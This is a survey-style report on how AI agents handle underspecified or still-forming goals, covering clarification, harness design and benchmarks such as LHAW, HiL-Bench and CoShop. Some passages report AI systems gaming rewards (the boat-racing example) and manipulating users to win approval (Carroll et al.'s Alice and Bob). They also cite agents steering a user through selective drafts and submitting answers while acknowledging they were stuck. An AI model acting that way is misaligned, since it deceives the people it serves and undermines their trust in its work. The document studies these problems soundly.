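# Underspecified goals in open-ended agent tasks: asking, inferring and training

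## What agents are given to do, and the argument that training is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file system. It acts on a person's request, reads the results of each action, and continues until the work seems finished. Requests often leave out information that affects which result would be right, and researchers call such requests underspecified. Some researchers expect better training to teach agents to handle the missing information. Others argue that it has to come from the person, so agents need ways to ask questions, show drafts and check in, and that the software around the model should provide them.

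### Models, weights and harnesses

An agent's model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training that stay fixed while it works for a user. On its own, the model keeps no memory between calls and cannot run commands, only write requests to run them. The harness carries out those requests. It is the software around the model, made up of its tools, prompts, memory, permissions and ways of reaching the user. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "harness" more narrowly to mean the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls.

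Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, distinguishes the harness (the running loop) from the scaffolding (the instructions and tool descriptions). It also records the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness, which makes "harness" cover everything besides the model. This broader sense suits this subject because the dispute is over what has to be outside the model's weights.

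Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from automated checks such as pass-or-fail tests, human preferences, or another model acting as judge. Applying this process to whole tasks is called end-to-end training. An engineer who wants an agent to plan before it acts could write a planning step into the harness. With end-to-end training, the engineer instead rewards good finished work, and the model can learn to plan if planning earns higher rewards.

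### A closed task and an open-ended one

"Make these tests pass" is a closed task. The tests exist before the agent starts, the agent can run them any number of times, and people will agree on whether the agent succeeded. The tests can also serve as the reward in training.

Suppose the head of sales at a manufacturing company asks an agent to "prepare the quarterly sales report for the board." The agent has the sales database and the company's shared drive, and it can add up figures, draw charts and write clean prose, but the request leaves three things unclear. "Quarter" could mean a calendar quarter or a quarter of the company's financial year. The readers might be only the directors, who know the business, or also a bank that will receive the same papers. And the report presumably has a purpose that the request doesn't state, such as winning approval for more sales staff, presenting a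 weak quarter as a blip, or preparing the board for the closure of a product line. The head of sales may know which of these she wants and not have thought to mention it, or she may not have decided.

In this report, a task is "open-ended" if the standard for success is incomplete when the work begins. Some researchers instead use the word for agents that invent their own tasks and have no final objective, as in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025).

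### The argument in five premises

The case for building interaction around the model, instead of waiting for training to make it unnecessary, runs as follows.

1. In open-ended tasks the goal is not fully determined when work starts.
2. What is missing changes which result is right.
3. The agent often cannot infer it from context.
4. So it must come from the person while work goes on.
5. Training cannot supply it, so interfaces outside the weights must.

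*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of **Premise 1**. It argues that in some tasks, a person's standard for success forms only as they look at candidate results. For example, a user asks for an image of a modern coffee shop, sees several, and realises she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. A system could not have found that preference by reading her first request more closely, because the request did not contain it. Other tasks, such as formatting references or converting units, need little of this discovery, and a project can move from a phase where the standard is unsettled to a settled one that a machine may handle alone.

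The user research behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) provides some observational support. People working with a computer-operating agent changed their minds partway through, differed over what was good enough, and held preferences they did not think to disclose. A goal can be unstated, ambiguous or not yet formed, and premise 1, read strictly, covers only the last of these. A head of sales who means the fiscal quarter but forgets to write "fiscal" has a fully formed goal. The argument needs a looser version of the premise, in which the goal is incomplete as far as the agent can tell.

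*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) supports **Premise 2** with results from 173 ambiguous financial questions. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" has two correct answers for 2023: $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that holds its apps. When given the intended reading, the five models in one comparison answered between 90 and 95 percent correctly, so they could do the financial work. When they had to find the intended reading by asking a simulated user (a program standing in for the person) yes-or-no questions, none scored above 28.9 percent.

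Wang and colleagues list fiscal versus calendar year as a standard ambiguity, though only seven of their questions depend on the time period. *FinRetrieval* (2026), which tests how well agents fetch financial data, includes an example involving the gun maker Smith & Wesson. The company's financial year ends in April, so the database treats its fourth fiscal quarter of 2015 as January through March. Agents commonly looked up October through December instead, which in a board report would mean accurate sales figures for the wrong months.

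Purpose also matters, though its effect is harder to measure. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, observe that the right shape for a summary of a report can depend on whether the reader is about to walk into a meeting, writing a proposal or new to a project. Many other omissions are harmless. An agent doesn't need to ask the head of sales which shade of blue she wants in the bar charts, for example, so premise 2 has to be checked separately for each gap.

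The evidence divides most visibly on **Premise 3**. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. But 52 percent of the useful requirements that users added in later messages could have been worked out from the project itself. In their example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. The agent can discover this by reading the logs, without asking anyone.

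So an agent could have found about half of what users added, in a kind of work that leaves unusually thorough records. The information needed for the sales report probably splits in a similar way. Last quarter's board papers, if they are on the shared drive, will show which months to cover. They are much less likely to show that the head of sales now wants to close a product line. Molinaro and colleagues accept that inference can suggest candidate goals but deny that it can give a complete account, because a person's priorities and constraints may not be visible to the system.

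Fourati and colleagues go further and argue that even perfect inference might not satisfy the user. Suppose the system predicts the café she would eventually come to like and delivers it at once. She may still reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have led her to it. This argument is philosophical and is not based on an experiment. It seems stronger for exploratory design than for a report due on Thursday, where a good guess with two lines of explanation might well satisfy her.

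**Premise 4** follows from the first three only if somebody has to fill the gap correctly, but an agent can also just choose. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness in which a planning agent expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, which users of an earlier version had to write themselves. From one sentence requesting a retro video game maker, the planner produced a specification with 16 features, including sound, music and shareable links that the prompt had not mentioned. The engineer much preferred the resulting program to one that a single agent built from the same sentence, in which the game did not respond to the controls. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much and had other components besides the planner, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the invented specification. But it does show that people sometimes accept choices they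 never made, at least where many different results would please them. An agent does not have that freedom when it chooses which quarter a report should cover, because the user needs a particular one.

The words "while work goes on" also matter, because if people could write down everything at the start, a long form would be enough and nobody would need check-ins. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, the announcement of a system for live conversation by voice and video, says that for most real work users cannot specify their requirements in full and walk away. That is a developer's judgement about its market. Premise 1 supports it better than the announcement does, because a person who forms her view by looking at a draft cannot report that view before the draft exists.

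### Two readings of premise 5

The claim that training cannot supply the missing information has more than one reading. On one reading, the model's weights cannot contain this user's answer, because training ended before the head of sales typed her request, and other companies' board reports don't include her decision about the product line. Training can teach a model what is likely, for instance that a board report more often follows the financial year than the calendar year, and that is sometimes enough. When it isn't, the agent has to get the information during the work. In *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make the related observation that an ambiguous question looks like uncertainty that no further knowledge could remove, until the agent is able to ask a follow-up.

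On the other reading of premise 5, the weights cannot contain *the skill of getting the answer*. That skill includes noticing that "quarter" is ambiguous, checking the shared drive before asking anyone, asking one useful question, and judging when a rough draft would get more information from the head of sales than a question would. This reading is a prediction about the limits of training, and the first reading does not support it. Medical school can teach doctors how to take a history even though they cannot know a patient's symptoms in advance.

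The two readings also require engineers to build different things. If only the answer is missing from the weights, the harness must give the model a way to reach the user and store the reply, and a trained model might handle the rest. If the skill is missing too, engineers must also write the procedure themselves, with rules for when to stop, what to show and whom to ask.

How often an agent asks the user questions depends on its harness as well as its training. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for running software systems, and found that the same model asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs under one harness and 10.5 percent under another. This result does not show that training cannot produce the skill, because the model plainly had some disposition to ask, even though under the second harness it mostly did trial runs without asking.

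### Interaction first, or absorption into the model

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that, before pursuing full autonomy, developers should build systems in which people guide and correct agents and answer their questions, and should measure progress by how well the systems work with people. Much of the case rests on current failings, namely invented facts, misread instructions and unclear legal responsibility, so better models would weaken a good part of it. Fourati and colleagues instead base their case for human participation on the unsettled goal, a reason meant to hold however capable agents become. They add that they are not arguing against automation.

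However, later models have not needed some of the machinery that engineers built by hand for earlier ones. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so they added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets had become, in Anthropic's words, "dead weight". *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports a similar small-scale result in modular arithmetic, where a model trained to reason at greater length matched and then outperformed a model with shorter reasoning and a search procedure wrapped around it.

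Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran the broadest test in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They gave agents 30 machine-learning problems from public competitions and 40 open problems from scientific research, and held the model, hardware and time limit equal. With every frontier model they tried, a single session with a few basic tools did at least as well as four elaborate open-source harnesses. One of the elaborate harnesses did better on average only with a smaller model. They hypothesize that post-training inside a tool-using loop now teaches models the searching and error recovery that engineers used to program by hand.

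In these cases, the models absorbed methods for reaching a goal that someone had already set. Each competition problem came with a written description and a hidden score, and each research problem came with a published result to beat, so the models did not have to discover anyone's intentions. The largest gain that Brilliantov and colleagues measured came from letting the model read files and run code directly, which the harness provides. A channel to the head of sales may be more like that access than like the search procedures that turned out to be redundant.

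Still, some who expect absorption think it will extend to vague goals. The small model that Nachkov and colleagues tested failed on deliberately ambiguous tasks, sometimes giving up early and sometimes exploring too little, but they see no reason why training could not teach such higher-order skills. Thinking Machines accepts that people must stay involved but draws the opposite conclusion from premise 5. It argues that interactivity has to be part of the model because hand-made components will fall behind as models improve. Its system processes sound, video and text and produces sound and text in slices of a fifth of a second, so that the model itself learns when to speak, wait or interrupt. The published tests cover things such as response delay, handling interruptions and speaking on cue, which are quite different from finding out what a sales report is for.

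## Goals that are unstated, ambiguous or not yet formed

According to Premise 1, the goal of an open-ended task is not fully determined when work starts. Four situations fit that description, and only one of them involves a person who hasn't yet decided what she wants. Asking the person directly distinguishes the situations fairly well, because the replies differ.

| Situation | In the sales report | Her reply when the agent asks |
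|---|---|---|
| Unstated fact: she knows something relevant and left it out | A bank will also receive the report | She answers at once |
| Ambiguous wording: her words have several readings | "Quarter" may mean the calendar or the financial quarter | She picks a reading, perhaps surprised that there was another |
| Delegated choice: she would accept any of several results | The order of the regional charts | "You decide" |
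| Unformed goal: she has no settled preference | Whether to recommend closing a product line | "I'm not sure", or an answer she drops on seeing a draft |

Researchers have mostly studied unstated facts and ambiguous wording, and their terms vary. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves "underspecified" for a request that poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it. A careful reader can find the competing readings in an ambiguous request, but nothing in the wording marks a missing fact, and a model can fill the gap with an assumption without saying so. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, makes the same distinction and tests omissions by running agents on the incomplete version of a task. It classes an omission as critical if the agents consistently fail and benign if they do as well without the missing information.

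The two gaps also affect agents differently. *AM-Bench* (2026), which separately removes parts of a task or makes them ambiguous, found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. When the goal was missing, agents completed fewer tasks than when it was ambiguous, and they used about 7,200 fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One plausible explanation is that agents can compare possible meanings of an ambiguous goal but have none to compare when the goal is missing.

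*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts a request as underspecified only when its wording and the available context together fail to settle what the agent should do. The same request from the head of sales could be underspecified at one company but not at another, where a style guide on the shared drive defines "quarter" as always meaning the financial quarter.

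Delegated choices are easy to confuse with the other gaps because the request omits both. The head of sales mentioned neither the order of the charts nor the bank, and only the bank matters to her. A choice can also be partly delegated. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents shop and book travel for simulated users, still gives an agent partial credit when it misses a "soft" preference. A traveller might prefer a king-size bed and still be fairly happy without one.

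### A goal that is complete but wrong

A person can also state an objective in full and get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to spin in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. The objective gave every way of playing a definite score, so a search for gaps would have found none. The head of sales makes the same kind of mistake if she types "second quarter" when the board is meeting about the third. An agent that asks only about vague words will miss the error, but one that reads the meeting agenda might catch it.

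Other cases are harder to classify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the objectives given to AI systems with contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do and what each receives in every possible situation. Real contracts are almost never complete, because people cannot foresee everything, careful drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

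In their main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will knock it over. A hired worker whose contract also doesn't mention the vase will walk around it, because law and custom add an implied term against breaking the client's things. A reward function puts a number on every outcome, so leaving vases out of it gives them no value. Leaving them out of an English instruction doesn't necessarily imply anything about their value, so an agent that works from language can treat the omission as a gap and fill it as the worker does, from common norms and without asking.

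Parties to a contract sometimes leave terms open on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, much as the head of sales might leave the report's recommendation open until she has seen the figures. Economists have also studied who should make the decisions a contract doesn't cover. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, joint profit is highest when authority goes to the party whose uncontracted decisions affect that profit more. These models concern owners and firms, but they suggest a rough rule for delegation, in which the agent arranges the charts and the head of sales decides the message.

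*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would define the right behaviour for every possible input. Even a person who knows exactly what she wants will write an incomplete contract, so this literature supports only the looser version of premise 1, in which the goal is incomplete as far as the agent can tell. The stricter version requires evidence that people's goals can themselves be unsettled.

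### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. The others require that the solver can represent the problem's states, the moves between them and any knowledge gained on the way. These representations must also match how the real world behaves, and everything must take a practical amount of computation.

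Designing a house does not meet these criteria. In Simon's example, the client tells the architect the size of the family and the budget, but even after further conversation the goals are still quite incomplete. More requirements emerge during the work. When the architect turns to the heating, for example, the required room temperature and the coldness of the winters become relevant. At any moment the architect is solving a fairly well-structured problem, such as choosing a heating system, although the project as a whole is not well structured.

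In Simon's account, most of the missing requirements come from the architect's memory, from handbooks and from specialists. The client supplies few of them, and Simon says we should expect even fewer when the architect is more distinguished. He concludes that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI needs no fundamentally new methods for the ill-structured ones. A goal that is unsettled at the start is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit on automation. But Simon's account is more convincing for requirements that somebody already knows, such as winter temperatures, than for whether the client will like the house.

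The planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber were less optimistic. Their 1973 article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* set out and popularized the idea of "wicked problems", such as poverty and street crime. Planners cannot define such a problem before they start solving it, because each definition implies a remedy. Someone who traces poverty to low wages, for instance, will look for different solutions from someone who traces it to poor schooling. Wicked problems also have no clear point at which they are solved and planners can stop. Their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, people with different values judge them differently, and every serious attempt has consequences that nobody can undo.

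The board report shares some of these features. The head of sales may not know what the report should argue until she sees possible versions, and nothing in the task marks when it is finished. But she can discard a draft and lose almost nothing, which a city cannot do with a motorway. Most agent tasks are less wicked than public policy in this respect, so agents can explore the goal through disposable drafts, an option Rittel and Webber's planners lacked.

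### Preferences that people construct while choosing

Psychologists have more direct evidence that people's preferences can be unsettled. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct preferences while expressing them, instead of reporting ones they already hold. The main evidence is that people can give opposite answers when asked for the same preference in two equivalent ways.

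Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. When gamblers chose between them, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher. If these people had a fixed preference between the two bets, one of the two methods failed to reveal it.

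Economists tried hard to eliminate such reversals by raising the stakes and running the experiments themselves, but the effect persisted. It eventually disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments or careers. A head of sales who has prepared twenty board reports probably has firm views about their layout but may have none about how to tell the directors that a product is failing.

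### Helping users build preferences

Tests of clarifying questions usually assume that the user can answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) rejects this assumption and argues that agents should both elicit people's preferences and help people form them. For example, someone buying her first hiking boots cannot say what lug depth she wants if she has never heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole.

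The user model, CoPref, sorts product features into three classes from economics. A shopper can state her preference on a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as the agent asks. She needs to see examples before she can state one on an "experience" feature, and she needs an explanation first for a "credence" feature, such as a choice between two similar fabrics. The simulated shopper begins with views on only a few features and forms a view on another when the agent brings it up in a way that suits its class.

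To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned each about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases where they had asked for examples and 75 percent where they had asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so the study shows that people can produce an answer after some help, but not that the answer would last or that different examples would have led to the same one.

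The team then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books, each based on a real person's history. The target is the last item the person bought or rated highly. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed by that point, and the attempt succeeds if she picks the target.

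Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 percent when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6 percent when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 percent when it could learn every preference by asking questions, but 27.7 percent when learning some of them required examples or explanations. All five models asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations of technical features.

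The highest score in any product category was 56 percent, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. The best scores on films and books were 46 and 20 percent. Agents can score higher than this with fuller item descriptions. When the researchers replaced the agent's descriptions of items with complete catalogue entries, the score of GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, rose from 46 to 63 percent on films.

Some of the difficulty comes from the simulation. The researchers used statistics from each person's history to assign features to classes, and for books this made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers. A simulated reader could therefore not ask for a favourite author until the agent had explained something about authors. The software that interpreted the agents' messages also correctly identified the subject of a question only 74 percent of the time, so some sensible questions probably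 had no effect.

A more basic limit is that the shopper's target never changes, so the simulation represents an unformed goal by hiding a formed one. *AcCoRD* does the same with "triggered" preferences. In its example, a user wants carbon-fibre plates in her running shoes only after the agent mentions a shoe that has them, but the simulated user's instructions contain this preference from the start. In shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, scored 0.80 out of 1 on ordinary withheld preferences and 0.23 on triggered ones. The gap was smaller in travel booking, where it scored 0.88 and 0.65.

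Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *DiscoverLLM* that their simulated users discover things they were already disposed to want. A real person may start with no direction and form the goal entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the result. These experiments therefore measure how well agents bring out a hidden goal, and the case where no goal exists yet remains largely untested.

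### Three hard cases

Suppose a client rejects a proposed logo with only "not that," and cannot say what she wants instead when the agent asks. Kim and colleagues describe a similar user, who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong to him, but he can only suggest "a unique tone." He finds an emotional version too much and a restrained one too distant. Each rejection narrows the range, and after several more attempts he realises that he wants an essay that reveals something personal while holding back emotion. In the logo case, the agent would probably learn more by showing the client two deliberately different designs than by asking another question.

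A client who rejects a design by saying "not that" may have a stable taste that she cannot put into words, or she may not have formed a preference yet. The agent could check by showing her the same designs in a different order or a week later. If she makes the same choice, a model might be able to predict what she will like from her past choices of brochures and packaging. If her choice depends on the order, she has no definite preference to predict yet.

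Conflicting demands are different because the user has stated them all. The head of sales wants a one-page report that also gives every product's figures for every region, but they won't all fit. She hasn't said how much of one demand she would give up for the other. A user in this position may already know, may be happy to let the agent decide, or may never have considered it.

How the agent asks about the trade-off can change the answer. Slovic describes an experiment with two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67 percent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups had to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same choice. She might likewise answer "Which matters more, brevity or completeness?" differently from "How many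 extra pages would you accept for the regional figures?" It is safer to show her a one-page version and a four-page version to compare.

In the third case, the agent's own work changes the user's goal. Suppose the head of sales asks for a neutral report. The draft opens with a chart of one product line's falling sales, and she decides that the report should recommend closing the line. If the figures were new to her, she learned something from the draft, and she would probably have welcomed that at the outset. But if the agent chose the chart because a report with a single message is easier to write, and left out the line's high profit margin, then it steered her, even though her new instruction would be worded the same in both cases.

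### The objection from eventual approval

Someone who doubts premise 1 can accept all of these cases and still argue that the agent has a fixed objective, which is to produce whatever the person will eventually approve. The person doesn't need to know in advance what that will be, just as a patient doesn't need to know which drug will cure her. On this view, an unformed goal is an unknown fact about the future, which an agent could learn to predict and developers could use as a training target. The objection works well for many tasks. For example, the head of sales will reject a report on the wrong months if she notices the error, regardless of which drafts she sees along the way.

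The reply is that approval depends on what the person saw along the way as well as on the final result. The head of sales might approve a recommendation to close the product line after one sequence of drafts, and a recommendation to keep it after another. If so, "the report she will approve" does not pick out a single report. Simon makes a related point about houses. An architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, and a client might happily accept either.

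Users can also approve the wrong result when their goal is fixed. In CoShop's clothing tests, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations for 65 percent of shoppers, but only 56 percent picked it. The other shoppers who were shown the target accepted a different item, in many cases because the conversation had not developed the preferences that would have distinguished the items.

If developers reward an agent for approval, it may also learn to change the person instead of improving its work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly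 satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically with a reward function that changes in response to the AI's actions. In their simplest example, a system can expose a person, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. A system that uses only his original ratings will leave him alone. The mathematics does not determine which ratings the system should use.

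A defender of the objection could respond by counting only approval that people give with full information and no manipulation. That helps with the missing profit margin, but it requires someone to decide which influences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each one either rewarded influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best action. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains treatments helps to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

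How much this weakens the objection depends on the task. Researchers could measure the effect by giving similar people the same request but different first drafts. The final reports would almost certainly agree on the choice of quarter, but they might differ on the future of a product line. If they did, her approval would be weak evidence that the agent had served her well, unless she had also seen a fair case for keeping the line open.

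## What agents do when a request leaves something out

In most experiments on incomplete requests, researchers take a task whose right answer they already know, remove part of the request, and check whether agents still reach that answer. This makes it fairly easy to test premise 2, that the missing part changes which result is right. These experiments mostly don't cover unformed goals.

### Removing information and giving it back

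Studies usually compare the same agent under three conditions: with the complete request, with a reduced request, and with the reduced request plus a way to question a simulated user who has the complete one. The drop in success from the complete to the reduced request measures the effect of the missing information. The rise in success when the agent can ask questions measures how much of that drop it recovers.

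In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this design to 500 problem reports from open-source software projects. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary without details such as error messages and code. The agents almost never asked about the missing details unless their instructions encouraged it. When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own.

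The study divides the agent's job into three abilities: noticing that something is missing, asking for it in a way that gets a useful reply, and using the reply in the work. An agent preparing the sales report could fail at any of them. It might not notice that "quarter" could mean the calendar quarter or the financial quarter. It might notice but ask only "Any other preferences?" Or it might ask which quarter is meant, be told the financial one, and still total the sales for the calendar one.

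OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes a simpler comparison, without questions, on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The prompts normally contain all the context. For one test, the researchers cut them to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing directions such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts in each field judged GPT-5's work worse than with the full prompts, mainly because the model struggled to work out the context. A capable professional could probably have found or decided much of what the researchers cut, so this test is more about inference than about asking. It also shows that the problem extends beyond software.

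### LHAW's 285 incomplete tasks

*LHAW* covers more kinds of gap. It takes tasks from three existing benchmarks and uses a language model to identify the separate pieces of information in each request. The model scores each piece on how much damage its loss would do and how easily an agent could guess it, then deletes one or two. A deleted piece can belong to the goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule or threshold), an input (which file or source to use) or the context (background such as company jargon).

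One task asks for a payroll spreadsheet. The original version tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The reduced version names the same files but doesn't say what to calculate. It still asks for a "Total Earnings" column, so a careful agent might infer the calculation.

Because such cases are hard to judge by reading, the researchers ran agents on each reduced task several times. Outcome-critical gaps always led to failure, while divergent gaps led to varied results, with some attempts succeeding. Other gaps were benign. The researchers also discarded reductions that created a different but valid task. For example, "Find all users" is a valid request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

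The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. The table gives success rates averaged across the four or five models tested on each benchmark, where success means at least one of three attempts passed.

| Source of the tasks | Complete request | Reduced request | Reduced request with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (work with many outside tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
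| TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The average drops partly reflect the mix of gaps the researchers chose, so the results for each class are more informative. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 100 percent to 14 percent and recovered to 70 percent when the model could ask. On the benign tasks, it scored 90 percent without asking. Premise 2 therefore holds for only some gaps.

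### Noticing the gap

LHAW told its agents that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it, a hint that ordinary users don't provide. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on the code-repair tasks, and its success rate stayed at about 73 percent. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, slightly above its score with complete requests.

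However, an agent that asks often does not necessarily notice when information is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving agents either a full report or a vague one and letting them decide whether to ask questions. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked needless questions about 3 percent of the full reports and failed to ask about 18 percent of the vague ones. With a neutral instruction, it failed to ask about 44 percent of the vague ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction, while Llama 3.1, once encouraged, asked about more than 90 percent of reports of both kinds. These two models were right about half the time, no better than chance.

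Studies differ on whether vague or missing details do more harm. When *LHAW* replaced details in about 230 office-task variants with vague phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19 percent. When it deleted the details, the model succeeded on 30 percent. *LHAW* suggests that a deletion may be easier to recognise. Some of its deletions were conspicuous, including one that left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". In *AM-Bench*, however, missing information did more harm than vague information.

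Some gaps are invisible until the agent starts work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 software and database tasks around such gaps. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent cannot guess or look up. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the written request. This is another reason for the interaction "while work goes on" in premise 4. Even if the user has settled everything in advance, the agent may not know what to ask until it has looked around.

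HiL-Bench penalises both missed and needless questions. Its simulated user gives an answer only when a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Recall (R) is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that target a blocker. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five blockers has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, which gives it a score of 14.5 percent.

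With all the details supplied, the four models tested solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 percent of the software tasks. When they had to ask for the details, they solved 5 to 39 percent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 percent of the software tasks. The drop is partly due to the test's design, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 90 percent chance of catching each of four independent blockers would catch all four about two-thirds of the time. But these models were far below 90 percent. The two GPT models asked about 14 to 27 percent of the blockers and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption.

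An agent can notice a gap in a request and still not ask about it. In 45 percent of one category of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and do much better. Scale AI, the company behind LHAW and HiL-Bench, keeps a live ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page. In early December 2026, the ranking listed Meta's Muse Wonder at about 80 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 65 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Older commentary on the same page lists Opus 4.6 at 24 percent, so comparing models within the ranking is safer than comparing them with the original paper's results.

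This progress suggests that models can learn to notice gaps, although Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks and some developers may have trained on similar ones. Models are still worse at noticing gaps than at technical work. Claude Opus 5 scored 57 percent on HiL-Bench but 99.4 percent on a set of fully described software tasks in Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*.

HiL-Bench also tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they cannot resolve. In other settings, recent models ask less. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, found that GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that operate phones, which worded their questions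 well but often didn't recognise that they needed to ask.

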